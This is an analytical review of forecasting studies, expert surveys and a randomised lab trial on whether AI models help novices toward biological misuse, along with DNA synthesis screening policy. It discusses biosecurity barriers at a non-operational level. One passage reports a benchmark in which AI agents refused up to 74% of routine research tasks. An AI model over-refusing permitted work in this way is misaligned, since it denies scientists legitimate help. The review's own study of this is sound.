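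*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a report in *China Science Daily*, relays US researchers' reactions, gathered by *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but said NIST had a lot to do in a short time and might not get the money. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought the policy would make DNA harder to misuse, but found some of its key terms vague. Esvelt hoped it would push companies to screen all their customers.

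Even if a law covers every supplier, its effectiveness depends on how well they screen. Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030 are that more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers, and that 90% of suppliers recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the field meets both goals, up to a fifth of suppliers could still be selling without full screening two years after the date of the forecasts. The share of suppliers that screen also overstates the protection, because someone with bad intentions would look for the ones that don't.

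Researchers have begun to measure how well screeners check customers, which is a separate skill from checking sequences. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* compared how well AI models and human screeners gathered information on customers who had ordered sequences of concern. The best model met 89.8% of the marking criteria on average and the people met 79.7%. The comparison favoured the models somewhat, since the researchers had refined the models' instructions against the marking scheme and gave the people only a briefing. The simulated customers had research backgrounds that a screener could verify, so the results are better evidence of how efficiently companies could clear honest customers than of how many dishonest ones they would catch.

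### What the forecasts leave out

If the experts' medians are right, in the 50% scenario the two packages would prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year. A government would want to weigh that benefit against the packages' drawbacks, which the study did not estimate. Scientists who run open-weight models on their own machines, to adapt them or to keep data private, would lose access to the best ones. Esvelt expects even the limited US policy to give university biosafety officers much more work. Mehta and Hopkins warn that large companies can afford to comply more easily than small ones, so the rules might protect established firms from competition. Sentinel Bio's 2030 goals include cheap and easy access for legitimate customers, which suggests that even supporters of screening see a risk of losing that access.

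The two packages also include only a few of the available safeguards. Developers can filter hazardous biology out of training data. In principle this suits open-weight models better than refusal training does, because a model trained on filtered data has less dangerous knowledge to reveal if a user removes its refusals. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) devotes a section to the governance of biological data and whole chapters to detecting outbreaks, tracing who caused them, and responding. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, who also worked on the interviews with virologists, told *Science* that screening was necessary but only one measure among many, and argued for more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

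Measures that work after an outbreak begins could have lowered the forecasts too. A vaccine that held an epidemic's toll to 20,000, below the study's threshold of 100,000, would prevent the forecast event as surely as refusing a DNA order. Vaccines and surveillance would also help against natural epidemics, while neither of the institute's packages would. Without forecasts for these alternatives, the study can't show whether closed weights and screening are the best use of a government's money or political effort.

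The forecasts also do not separate amateurs from states. A government with its own laboratories and trained staff does not need a chatbot's advice or mail-order DNA, and Mehta and Hopkins note that US intelligence agencies now state that active offensive programmes exist. This may help to explain why the median forecast stayed slightly above the 0.3% baseline even with both packages. Universal screening should stop some people who never use AI, which on its own would push the risk below the baseline. But if the experts thought most of the baseline risk came from state programmes and laboratory accidents, they had little reason to expect the packages to reduce it.

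## Forecasts checked against a laboratory trial

Nobody can score forecasts for 2028 until that year ends, but the outcome of one related set of forecasts is already known. In 2025 Active Site tested whether language models help beginners do laboratory work, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the result before anyone knew it. The median respondent expected 12% of beginners to finish the three core tasks with the internet alone and 27% to finish them with both the internet and language models. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%.

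### How the trial worked

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised controlled trial run by Active Site. Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned them to two groups. The 76 people in the internet group could search the web, watch videos and read forums, but could not ask anyone for help. The other 77 had the same access plus the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally screen out dangerous requests.

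From late June to late August 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone towards set goals, without instructions, and had to identify which of the stocked materials they needed. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus, which together model the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants practised these stages separately and with harmless materials. They also did a warm-up task in measuring small volumes of liquid and an extra task in measuring RNA. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group each came from.

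Earlier laboratory trials of this kind were pilots with ten participants or fewer, or were short. This trial cost $1.9 million, according to a post from METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, wrote the post.

Five of the 76 people in the internet group finished all three core tasks, as did four of the 77 people with models. The table compares these results with the success rates that Hong and colleagues assumed, based on pilot work, when deciding how many people to recruit.

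| Task | Assumed, internet alone | Assumed, with models | Actual, internet alone | Actual, with models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a virus | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The assumptions were close for growing cells without models and far too high for the other two tasks. The group with models did better at two of the three core tasks, yet slightly fewer of its members finished all three, because the successes were spread across different people. Fourteen of them produced the virus and 12 assembled the DNA, but only four completed everything. The group with models was also slightly ahead on the warm-up task (82% to 78%) and on measuring RNA (10% to 7%).

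Among all 153 participants, none of these differences was statistically significant, so chance alone could fairly easily have produced them. Growing cells came closest, but if models made no difference, a gap at least that large in their favour would still appear about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of those without, a statistically significant difference. Hong and colleagues did not adjust for making several comparisons, so this difference could still be due to chance. But the group with models also succeeded about six days sooner and with fewer attempts.

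Hong and colleagues then divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and the group with AI models was ahead on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people had to complete the earlier steps to reach the later ones, so a few persistent people could raise the figures across a whole task. After seeing the results, the researchers also built a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). AI most likely helped a little, but it may not have helped at all.

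### What size of effect the trial could have detected

Hong and colleagues had recruited enough people for a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%. Because so few people finished, the trial was much less sensitive than planned. They calculated afterwards that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. If 6.6% of people finish to begin with, doubling the odds raises that to about 12%, and tripling them raises it to about 17%. So if models had nearly doubled the number of beginners who could do all three tasks, the trial would probably have missed it.

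The confidence interval for the main result is just as wide. The data are compatible with models cutting the completion rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language summary, points out that one or two lucky participants could change the result of the comparison. If one more participant in the group with models had finished, the groups would have tied at five each.

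Even with such small numbers, chance is unlikely to explain why the forecasts for the model group were too high. If 27% of beginners could finish with a model's help, the probability of four or fewer finishers out of 77 would be less than one in a million. At 16%, the superforecasters' median, it would be about one in 280. The 12% forecast for the internet group is easier to defend, because at that rate five or fewer out of 76 would finish about 9% of the time. Respondents clearly expected too many people to succeed with models, but how far they overestimated the *difference* that models make is less certain, because the trial measured that difference imprecisely.

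Two of the researchers' decisions could have affected the comparison with the forecasts, but neither changes the conclusion. They counted the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as not finishing, and excluding them raises the completion rates only to 7.8% and 6.3%. They also lowered the target for producing the virus, after the trial ended but before they learned who was in which group, because they had supplied too little material to reach the original one. Keeping the original, stricter target could only have made the forecasts less accurate.

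### The forecasts by group

Parry and colleagues put their questions to 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| Median forecast | Internet alone | With models | Implied gain | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 points | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 1.3 |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 15 points | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.8 |

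The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Parry and colleagues conclude that the superforecasters were the most accurate and that the virologists did worst, despite their knowledge of laboratory work.

That is right about how many people would succeed, but much less clear about how much models would help. The virologists' medians imply that AI would raise the success rate by a third, and the superforecasters' medians imply that AI would double it, but the gain in percentage points is almost the same. The virologists were most wrong about what beginners could do without AI, perhaps because they do such work themselves. They expected 30% of people with almost no training to finish using only the internet, and 7% did.

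Active Site had made a similar mistake. When planning the trial, it assumed higher success rates for both groups than the median respondent forecast. Its assumption for the group with models was almost the same as the virologists' forecast.

### How firm the ranking is

With so few people in each group, the order of the medians could easily depend on who happened to take part. Parry and colleagues checked this by repeatedly drawing new sets of respondents from the real ones, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and recalculating the medians. In more than 75% of these resamples, the superforecasters had the lowest medians for both groups of participants, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. Parry and colleagues call the ordering "robust", which is a strong word for a result that may have failed in nearly a quarter of the resamples. But 75% is still well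 above the one in six expected by chance, since three groups can be ranked in six ways.

None of the direct comparisons between groups of forecasters was statistically significant. The closest was between virologists and everyone else on the trial group with models, with a p-value of 0.065. For superforecasters against all the experts, the p-values were 0.239 for the group with models and 0.727 for the internet group. These results do not show that the forecasters were equally good, because Parry and colleagues used t-tests, which compare averages, whereas the forecasts they report are medians. A few extreme answers can hide a difference between the typical members of two groups.

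They also scored each respondent individually, on 12 questions whose answers the trial had settled. Respondents answered each question with several values that marked out a range, and the scoring rule rewarded ranges that were both accurate and narrow. Suppose two people both give 8% as their middle estimate for the internet group. One is 80% sure that the answer lies between 5% and 15%, and the other is 80% sure that it lies between 1% and 50%. Both ranges contain the actual answer, 6.6%, but the first person scores better because their range is narrower. If the answer had been 40%, the first person would have scored much worse.

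The most accurate fifth, 15 people, consisted of ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. If accuracy were unrelated to group, the chance of the top 15 including no virologists would be about 1.5%. Two equally accurate groups of 30 would split the 15 places ten to five, or more unevenly, about 23% of the time. The scores are therefore fairly good evidence that the virologists did worse than the others, and weak evidence that the superforecasters did better than the biosecurity experts.

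Even the first of those conclusions needs some caution. Parry and colleagues tried other cut-offs before settling on the top fifth, a choice they describe as arbitrary. All 12 questions also concerned the same trial, and anyone who correctly guessed that beginners would struggle would have done well on most of them. The scores are therefore closer to a single test of judgement than to 12 separate ones.

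### Practical help and test scores

Forecasters overestimated what beginners would do with AI models' knowledge, but those in the institute's earlier survey had underestimated the knowledge itself. They expected AI to take years longer than it did to match top virologists on a written test. Both panels included superforecasters and biosecurity experts, so a general tendency to overrate or underrate AI cannot easily explain both errors.

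The test results may have contributed to the second error. METR's post notes that OpenAI's o3, one of the models available in the trial, had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Someone who knew that score could reasonably have expected a beginner with o3 to do far better than one without it. Beginners did do far better with models when the work was entirely at a computer. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the trial, pairs it with another study from the same month, in which novices with models were about four times as accurate on biology problems as novices without them.

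Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between test and laboratory results. First, experts write the test questions in technical language and include the relevant details, whereas a beginner may not know which details matter, what to ask next, or when an answer is wrong. Second, participants may not have used the models as effectively as they could have. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment could have helped a model diagnose the problem.

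Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that the heaviest users of the models did best at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to examine. Such a pattern might appear if poor use of the models were the main problem. But people who are struggling may also ask for more help, which would hide any benefit.

Between the second week and the eighth, participants with models came to think the models were helping them less, while those without became surer that a model would have helped. Like the forecasters, the group without models was judging a tool they had not been able to try on these tasks. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because people learn more from watching someone handle cells than from reading a description.

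Righetti writes in the METR post that nobody yet knows whether trials like this one overstate or understate how much AI helps people outside them. Active Site made the work easier than it would be for an attacker by supplying the laboratory and materials, simplifying some tasks and never asking anyone to complete a project from start to finish. But participants also faced limits that made it harder, since they had only eight weeks and could not study the subject outside their sessions. A determined person could take a year and use any tools that appeared in the meantime.

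### How respondents changed their minds

Three months after the first survey, Parry and colleagues showed respondents the trial's results and one another's forecasts, then asked them again about the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028. Of the 77 original respondents, 65 answered. Twenty-six lowered their forecast, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

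Forecasts clearly tended to fall. Of the 35 people who changed their forecasts, 26 lowered them. If they had been equally likely to move up or down, 26 or more would have moved down only about 0.3% of the time. The size of the fall is less certain. One of the study's charts shows a first-round median of 0.2%, which Parry and colleagues attribute to including the 12 people who did not return. Including those 12 people therefore changes the median as much as the trial's results did.

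A small change is reasonable, because the trial bears on only part of the risk. Suppose a forecaster starts at 0.3% and attributes two thirds of that to accidents, governments and trained scientists. Even if the trial convinced her that beginners with AI pose no danger, her forecast would still be 0.2%.

She would also have good reason not to be convinced, since the trial used models from mid-2025 and the question was about 2028. Two new models became available to participants while the trial was running. The result was also too imprecise to show that even the 2025 models gave no help.

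Respondents took the trial seriously as evidence about beginners. Parry and colleagues report that respondents cut their forecasts of how many novices could complete a full virus-making procedure by much more than they cut their forecasts of an outbreak. This would make sense if they thought beginners' laboratory skills account for only a modest part of the danger.

Respondents' accuracy about the trial also had little to do with their forecasts of the wider risk. In the first survey, the 15 most accurate respondents gave a median of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for all respondents. Those 15 still disagreed widely, with lower and upper quartiles of 0.01% and 0.725%, a more than 70-fold difference. After seeing the results, six of the 15 lowered their forecasts, eight kept them and one raised them, and their median fell to 0.10%.

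The answers were much closer together in the second survey. In the first, the upper quartile of the outbreak forecasts was 200 times the lower one (1% against 0.005%). Parry and colleagues suggest that seeing the trial results and other people's forecasts built a consensus, but the study cannot separate the two effects. Someone who sees that her forecast is a hundred times the median may move towards the group without learning anything new about biology. The 12 people who left may also have held more extreme views than those who stayed. If everyone had seen the trial results but only half had seen the other forecasts, comparing the two halves would have shown how much of the agreement came from evidence.

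### Forecasts for later trials

Parry and colleagues also asked respondents to imagine that Active Site repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models. If 5% of participants with models succeeded, about the same as in 2025, the median forecast of the chance of an outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%. It was 0.7% if models raised success from 5% to 25%, and 1.3% if 50% of participants with models succeeded. Respondents therefore thought a tenfold rise in beginners' success would make an outbreak a little over four times as likely.

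The 0.7% is puzzling beside the first-round answers, in which the median forecasts were that 27% of beginners would succeed with models and that the risk was 0.3%. One possible reason is that anyone who knows the 2025 result would see a jump from 5% to 25% in a single year as a sign of very fast progress, with more to come before 2028. Another is that the median forecasts for the trial and the outbreak came from different people.

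Respondents did not expect such a jump. After they learned the 2025 results, their median forecast for success with models was 7% in a 2026 repeat (quartiles 6% and 7.5%) and 11% in 2030 (quartiles 8% and 15%). Before the results came out, they had overestimated success with models by a factor of five. They now expected the success rate to double in about five years. The lower forecasts may be justified, or respondents may have given too much weight to one disappointing result, as forecasters had once given too little weight to how fast test scores were rising.

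A single repeat of the same size would not settle which. With 77 people in the group with models, five finishers would be 6.5% and six would be 7.8%, so only exactly five finishers would put the result between the quartiles for 2026. Even if the true success rate were 7%, that would happen only about 18% of the time. But a repeat could easily rule out 7% if the true rate had risen to about 25%. To detect smaller changes, researchers would need more participants, or tasks that more beginners can finish.

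Active Site says it is committed to repeating the trial, and Righetti has called for similar studies about every six months. Newer work gives indirect evidence about what a repeat might find.

Some of that work tests models without human beginners. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2 that measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out by itself. In an automated laboratory, a model that can plan and run such work might make the user's skill less important. But a simulation leaves out problems such as contaminated cells and handling mistakes, which Active Site's trial was meant to include.

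SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak and their colleagues argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026) that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills, and that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on inexperience as a safeguard. The trial partly supports this argument. More than half of the internet group taught themselves to grow cells, a skill people traditionally learn from a mentor, but about nine in ten of the group failed to produce the virus, even with the materials and equipment provided.

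*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a colleague, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It reports an analysis by SecureBio and RAND of the trial participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. The analysis focused on a planning step in the DNA task that participants could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the group with models as choosing suitable materials. Only 12 of them went on to succeed, so the main obstacle appeared to be clumsiness or inexperience with lab work.

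According to the notebooks, many of the 56 had requested several options, some right and some wrong, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both suitable materials and a suitable method in their final attempt. Counting only those people, the success rate at the hands-on stage could have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), compared with the original 21% (12 of 56). The models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. The newer models also handle beginners' vague questions better.

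This makes the respondents' forecast of 7% for 2026 look low. Sixty people in the group with models requested materials for the DNA task. If all 60 had planned correctly and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed it instead of 12. If completion of all three core tasks had increased in proportion, it would have risen from 5.2% to about 11%, which is what the median respondent expected in 2030. Better planning advice alone probably couldn't have raised it much further, because the 29 people who planned well may also have been the most capable in the laboratory. This estimate leaves out any effect of better advice on the other two tasks.

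## What working scientists and mixed panels said

Working life scientists made up a small part of the forecasting panels. Interviews and opinion surveys have reached more of them. These studies don't produce probabilities, but they record people's reasons, and later events have tested some of them.

The virologists whom Walsh and Gronvall interviewed in mid-2024 mostly doubted that AI would make much difference to biological risk in the near term. Zhang, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) report in *Generative AI for Biosciences* that about 76% of the 130 people they interviewed in universities, companies, government and policy organisations were concerned about the misuse of AI in biology. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the 76% includes everyone who said something substantial about misuse, even if they thought the danger was small.

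### What the virologists doubted

Walsh and Gronvall approached 84 people, 75 of whom they had found through peer-reviewed papers on virology policy. Fifty-four did not reply, six declined because they lacked time or felt they knew too little about AI, and three agreed but never set a date. The researchers interviewed the other 21 but left one interview out of their analysis because the interviewee, an epidemiologist, had little hands-on experience of virology. The remaining 20 interviewees came from 17 US institutions, and 19 of them were academic virologists.

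Most of the people approached had therefore already published on how their field should be governed. But very few interviewees knew much about the policy debate on AI and biology, and most did not yet use AI routinely in their research. Virologists with no interest in policy probably knew even less about the debate.

Several interviewees doubted that AI could design a more dangerous pathogen. They argued that nature is already the best at this and that scientists cannot do it routinely, so there is little reason to expect it of AI. This argument applies only to programs that design new biology. In several of the Forecasting Research Institute's scenarios, the danger is instead a chatbot that helps a beginner do work virologists already know how to do.

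Others could not see why an attacker would bother with AI when biology already offers deadly options. But if dangerous agents already exist, a lack of skill is one of the main things stopping people from using them, and a chatbot might supply that skill. The interviewees, however, were even more doubtful that general-purpose models could help a beginner write a detailed experimental plan than they were about specialised biology tools.

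That view was reasonable in mid-2024, and Walsh and Gronvall note that it agreed with published tests of earlier models. It also fits the poor planning advice beginners got in Active Site's trial, though newer models do better.

Some interviewees also asked why anyone who wanted to cause harm would choose something as unpredictable as biology. That unpredictability is a good reason to forecast a low baseline risk. It is less relevant to how much AI would raise that risk, and it would be a weaker reason if AI made biology easier to predict.

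Much of the scepticism came from interviewees' own experience of AI tools giving them wrong or incomplete answers. But they expected the tools to improve, and many said their opinions would probably change as they learned more. Some said they ought to be using AI more. Less than a year after the last interview, OpenAI's o3 matched the top team of virologists on the VCT, so the interviews are better evidence of what virologists thought in 2024 than of what they think now.

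When Walsh and Gronvall asked about risks in general, only some interviewees brought up dual-use research. Others worried about falsified data, convincing errors, and opaque models whose output peer reviewers cannot check. A few feared that young scientists who rely on AI will understand less of the underlying science and become worse at troubleshooting. A biologist who calls AI risky may mean any of these, most of which are unrelated to epidemics.

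### The evidence they would accept

Walsh and Gronvall had planned to ask about red teaming, in which testers try to get harmful help out of a model, and about other ways of assessing what models can do. Most interviewees did not know these methods. After the first few interviews, the researchers asked instead what evidence would show that an AI model could design a new pathogen. The study therefore cannot show what virologists think of written tests such as the VCT.

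Most of those who got the new question said they would want wet-lab results, and nobody thought computational results would be enough. Many first objected to the question itself, because a "novel" pathogen could be a slightly altered version of a known virus or something with a function that no one has seen before. The ambiguity mattered because the May 2024 US policy on dual-use research covered tools for designing a "novel biological agent". A university committee would have to decide which tools that covers, even though people with doctorates in the subject could not agree on what the words meant.

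The interviewees also recognised that the demand for laboratory evidence creates a dilemma, because proving that a tool can design a new pathogen would require someone to make one. They saw serious risks in doing that merely to test a tool, and little or no benefit, especially if the tool was built for something else. Walsh and Gronvall add that other countries might mistake such a test for weapons research.

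If the only experiment that would convince virologists is one they think nobody should do, governments will have to decide on weaker evidence. Active Site avoided a similar problem by giving beginners harmless materials, which works for testing whether a model can teach laboratory skills because the skills carry over to dangerous materials. A harmless stand-in for a new pathogen is harder to find, because a tool's success with a harmless design may not show what it would do with a dangerous one. Some interviewees said they might ask for less laboratory data in each new case once there were several proven examples of AI models designing new pathogens, which would reduce but not remove the need for dangerous experiments.

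### Controls on knowledge and on materials

Walsh and Gronvall asked every interviewee whether any computer experiments should be off-limits. Almost all opposed a fixed list of banned experiments. Some reasoned that the real danger lies in laboratory work, which would have to follow any computer experiment and is already covered by biosafety and biosecurity rules.

The virologists' reasoning holds for a university laboratory but is weaker for the people the forecasting studies are mostly about, since someone planning an attack at home will not ask a biosafety committee for approval. Synthesis screening fits the reasoning better because it applies when a design becomes physical and can cover people who work outside institutions.

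Some interviewees who opposed a list still supported other controls, though a yes-or-no questionnaire would have recorded them as opponents of restriction. A few said that researchers who work on certain pathogens should expect no privacy. Others thought some computer experiments made sense only in a controlled setting, open to a limited group of people. A developer that gives its most capable biology model only to vetted scientists restricts access in a similar way.

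US life scientists had expressed a similar preference in 2007, when the National Research Council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) surveyed them about dual-use research. According to the council's report, *A Survey of Attitudes and Actions on Dual Use Research*, the organisers used four focus groups to help design the questionnaire and invited 10,000 of the AAAS's more than 64,000 life scientist members to complete it. Of those invited, 1,570 did, a response rate of 15.7%.

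*Survey samples life scientists' views on 'dual use' research and bioterrorism* (2009), a National Academy of Sciences press release, reports that respondents were more willing to accept certification of researchers and limits on who may handle biological agents than any control over the knowledge that research produces. Most wanted their professional societies to write a code of conduct, but only a minority wanted more federal oversight. They saw a potential but not overwhelming risk of a bioterrorist attack in the next five years, and most thought dual-use knowledge or techniques were unlikely to contribute to one.

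Definitions were a problem then too. Fewer than half of the respondents who said they did dual-use research thought their work fell into any of the seven categories of concern that the government's advisory board had listed.

Model safeguards control knowledge, and scientists in 2007 liked that kind of control least. They may dislike it less when it applies to a chatbot's answers to the public rather than to their own publications, but neither study covered that question. Academics have since complained, though, about safeguards that interfere with their work. Those interviewed by Zhang and colleagues wanted checks that fit into their normal work and do not flag plainly legitimate requests, such as an order from a researcher authorised to study the pathogen in question. In interviews for NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), specialists also suggested that model safeguards often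 restrict beneficial uses.

A test of the models supports the complaint. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 61 routine analyses adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that looked like ordinary research but concealed a hazard. They tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it act as an agent. Depending on the combination, agents refused 7% to 74% of the routine tasks and 1% to 62% of the hazardous ones. Many refused routine tasks at least as often as hazardous ones. Most refusals came from filters that the AI companies apply to a request before the agent starts to reason about it.

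Because Wintermute and colleagues deliberately hid the hazards, their results do not show how models respond to an open request for help with a weapon. The figures for routine work are more informative for scientists. At the lower end, a safeguard is an occasional nuisance, but at 74% most biologists would give up on the model or switch to one without the filter, perhaps an open-weight model, and the developer could no longer see what they were doing.

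The virologists' main request was that experts in virology and AI help write the rules, rather than comment on a finished draft. Many traced their worries about politics to the COVID-19 pandemic, when they believed politicised fear had led to calls for overly broad restrictions on their work. They often thought a single international policy was unachievable, though countries might at least agree on what such a policy should cover. If they are right, a worldwide rule to keep frontier models closed-weight, which the institute's respondents had to assume, would be very hard to achieve.

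### How often biologists think about misuse

Asking biologists about AI and weapons is most useful if they have thought about weapons before. Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025), in *Unmet Expectations*, provide some evidence on whether they have, although their survey did not mention AI. In January and February 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT, they emailed 347 people at one leading US research university and received 183 responses. They excluded 56 from people who had rushed or failed an attention check, and analysed the other 127. The respondents were mostly postdoctoral researchers, graduate students and faculty, and all of them worked in laboratories that directly manipulate DNA or RNA in living things, cells or viruses.

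To keep the questionnaire short, Greene and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one set of questions. Thirty-five people answered questions about laboratory accidents, 37 about deliberate misuse of material from their laboratory, and 33 about published information that others could misuse. The remaining 22 got a different set.

| Risk | Had formal training on it | Faculty who considered it as often as they thought a typical scientist should | Others who did so |
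|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory accidents | 70% | 3 of 6 | 4 of 19 |
| Deliberate misuse | 13% | 1 of 7 | 1 of 24 |
| Harmful information | 7% | 4 of 6 | 4 of 22 |

The most common answer from non-faculty respondents was that they had never or almost never considered deliberate misuse in connection with their own laboratory. Large majorities said the subject never or almost never came up at lab meetings.

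Of the respondents who answered the question about misuse, 82% agreed at least slightly that they had an unofficial responsibility to consider the risk. Almost all respondents thought a typical researcher in their field should consider each risk at least once a year. Only seven thought career pressures encouraged scientists to do so.

The survey was small, and the 13% with training on misuse is about four people. If the respondents were a random sample, the true share at that university could be anywhere from about 4% to 30%. Even the top of that range is far below the 70% with training on accidents. Greene and colleagues think the people who did not respond were probably even less engaged, which is plausible, though some may have been too busy to respond.

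Some of the neglect may also reflect the low risk of the respondents' own work. Few worked with very dangerous organisms, and 71 of 91 said that carelessness in their laboratory could cause little or no harm. A scientist who studies harmless yeast has less reason to worry about theft than one who studies an airborne virus. But respondents set their standard for scientists in their own research community, who presumably do similar work, and only two of 31 met it for deliberate misuse.

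In the 2007 survey, by contrast, more respondents than the organising committee had expected had been worried enough to break off collaborations, drop projects or hold back results. The committee wondered whether some were overreacting, particularly where they had avoided working with foreigners. The anthrax letters had been sent only six years earlier, and people who cared about the subject may have been more likely to answer. The two surveys covered such different groups that comparing them cannot show whether concern faded in between.

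Good biologists may have spent almost no time thinking about how someone might misuse biology. If so, their answers to survey questions about AI-enabled attacks are first impressions of two unfamiliar subjects, misuse and AI. The virologists' unfamiliarity with red teaming suggests the same. Biologists' knowledge is most useful on questions closer to their daily work, such as how often an experiment fails and why. Even there, the virologists who forecast Active Site's trial greatly overestimated how well the beginners would do.

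### Disagreement among specialists

Even people who work on biosecurity full time disagree about AI. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice on tackling major global problems, asked more than a dozen of them whether recent advances in AI had changed their priorities. Its *Anonymous answers* contains 12 replies from officials, researchers and grantmakers. The interviews date from July 2024 at the latest, since one expert refers to Rishi Sunak as the British prime minister, and they were about a year old when published.

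One expert called ChatGPT "completely uninteresting" as a threat and considered the fear that chatbots would spread dangerous skills to be science fiction. Another feared that within a year AI might be very good at helping to create biological weapons. This expert worried most about people who do not know what they need to learn, and thought models might soon tell them without much prompting. A third had heard for 20 years that each new technology would turn everyone into a bioterrorist, and found the current discussion too alarmist. This expert still conceded that some of the new tools were powerful and spreading quickly.

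Later evidence gives some support to both ends of this range. Models improved very quickly at virology questions, as the worried expert expected. Active Site's trial supports the dismissive expert's claim that learning complex laboratory work from a chatbot is much harder than people suppose.

The experts agreed more about what to do. Five of the 12, including the one who dismissed chatbots, pointed to controls at the step where a digital design becomes physical material, and most of those five mentioned DNA synthesis. The expert who dismissed chatbots was worried about design tools, because they could produce dangerous sequences that would be missed by screening for resemblance to known pathogens. People can therefore support the same safeguard while disagreeing about which kind of AI makes it necessary.

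Protein designers have made related arguments. Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails* (2026), which summarises a *Nature* feature for a community that develops protein-design software, identifies turning a digital design into a working protein as the largest barrier to misuse. It also reports that many researchers see the tools as a net benefit to defence because they can speed up work on antitoxins, diagnostic tests and treatments. Those researchers know the tools well and also gain from keeping them open. Their case depends on how quickly defenders can turn a design into a usable product, since defenders face the same physical barrier as attackers.

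NTI interviewed a mixed group of over 30 specialists for a report in 2023. Its *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026* draws on interviews and other contact with 21 experts from academia, industry and policy in late 2025. The scan aimed to outline how AI capabilities in biology might develop over the next three years. It is useful for deciding which capabilities to ask forecasters about, but it does not provide the forecasts.

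### How Zhang and colleagues counted concern

Zhang and colleagues conducted the largest of these qualitative studies, with 130 interviews. They held the interviews by video over ten weeks, and each lasted 30 to 60 minutes. They say they chose people to reflect a range of roles, disciplines and viewpoints, but they do not report how they found them, how many refused, or when the interviews took place. Readers therefore cannot tell whether people who think the danger is exaggerated were as likely to be included as others.

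The interviewers worked from five guiding questions: what emerging risks or concerns the person anticipated where AI meets synthetic biology, how well current practices deal with threats from AI, what gaps existed, what interventions were most needed, and what role the person's own sector should play. These questions are useful for collecting ideas but poor for measuring concern, because they assume that there are risks and that something needs to be done, and interviewees didn't have to say how worried they were.

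The researchers then scored each interview 1 or 0 on each of four themes. An interview scored 1 if the person made a substantive comment showing "support, engagement, or direct relevance to the topic". Passing mentions scored 0. The table shows how many people in each sector scored 1. Functional screening means checking what an ordered DNA sequence would do, as well as whether it resembles a known danger.

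| Sector | Interviewees | AI misuse | Current screening inadequate | Functional screening | Governance standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 43 | 30 (70%) | 10 (23%) | 25 (58%) | 24 (56%) |
| Government | 29 | 19 (66%) | 13 (45%) | 15 (52%) | 21 (72%) |
| Academia | 41 | 34 (83%) | 24 (59%) | 24 (59%) | 35 (85%) |
| Policy | 17 | 16 (94%) | 14 (82%) | 12 (71%) | 16 (94%) |
| All | 130 | 99 (76%) | 61 (47%) | 76 (58%) | 96 (74%) |

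Under this rule, someone who explained at length why fears of AI misuse were overblown could score 1 for AI misuse, while someone who was deeply worried but spent the half hour on the cost of screening would score 0. The paper describes the same 99 people as having "expressed concern" in one place and as having highlighted the urgency of misuse in another, but the scoring rule doesn't guarantee that they did either. Similarly, the abstract describes the 74% as support for new governance frameworks, while the main text describes it as support for clearer standards, which a person could want without wanting a new framework.

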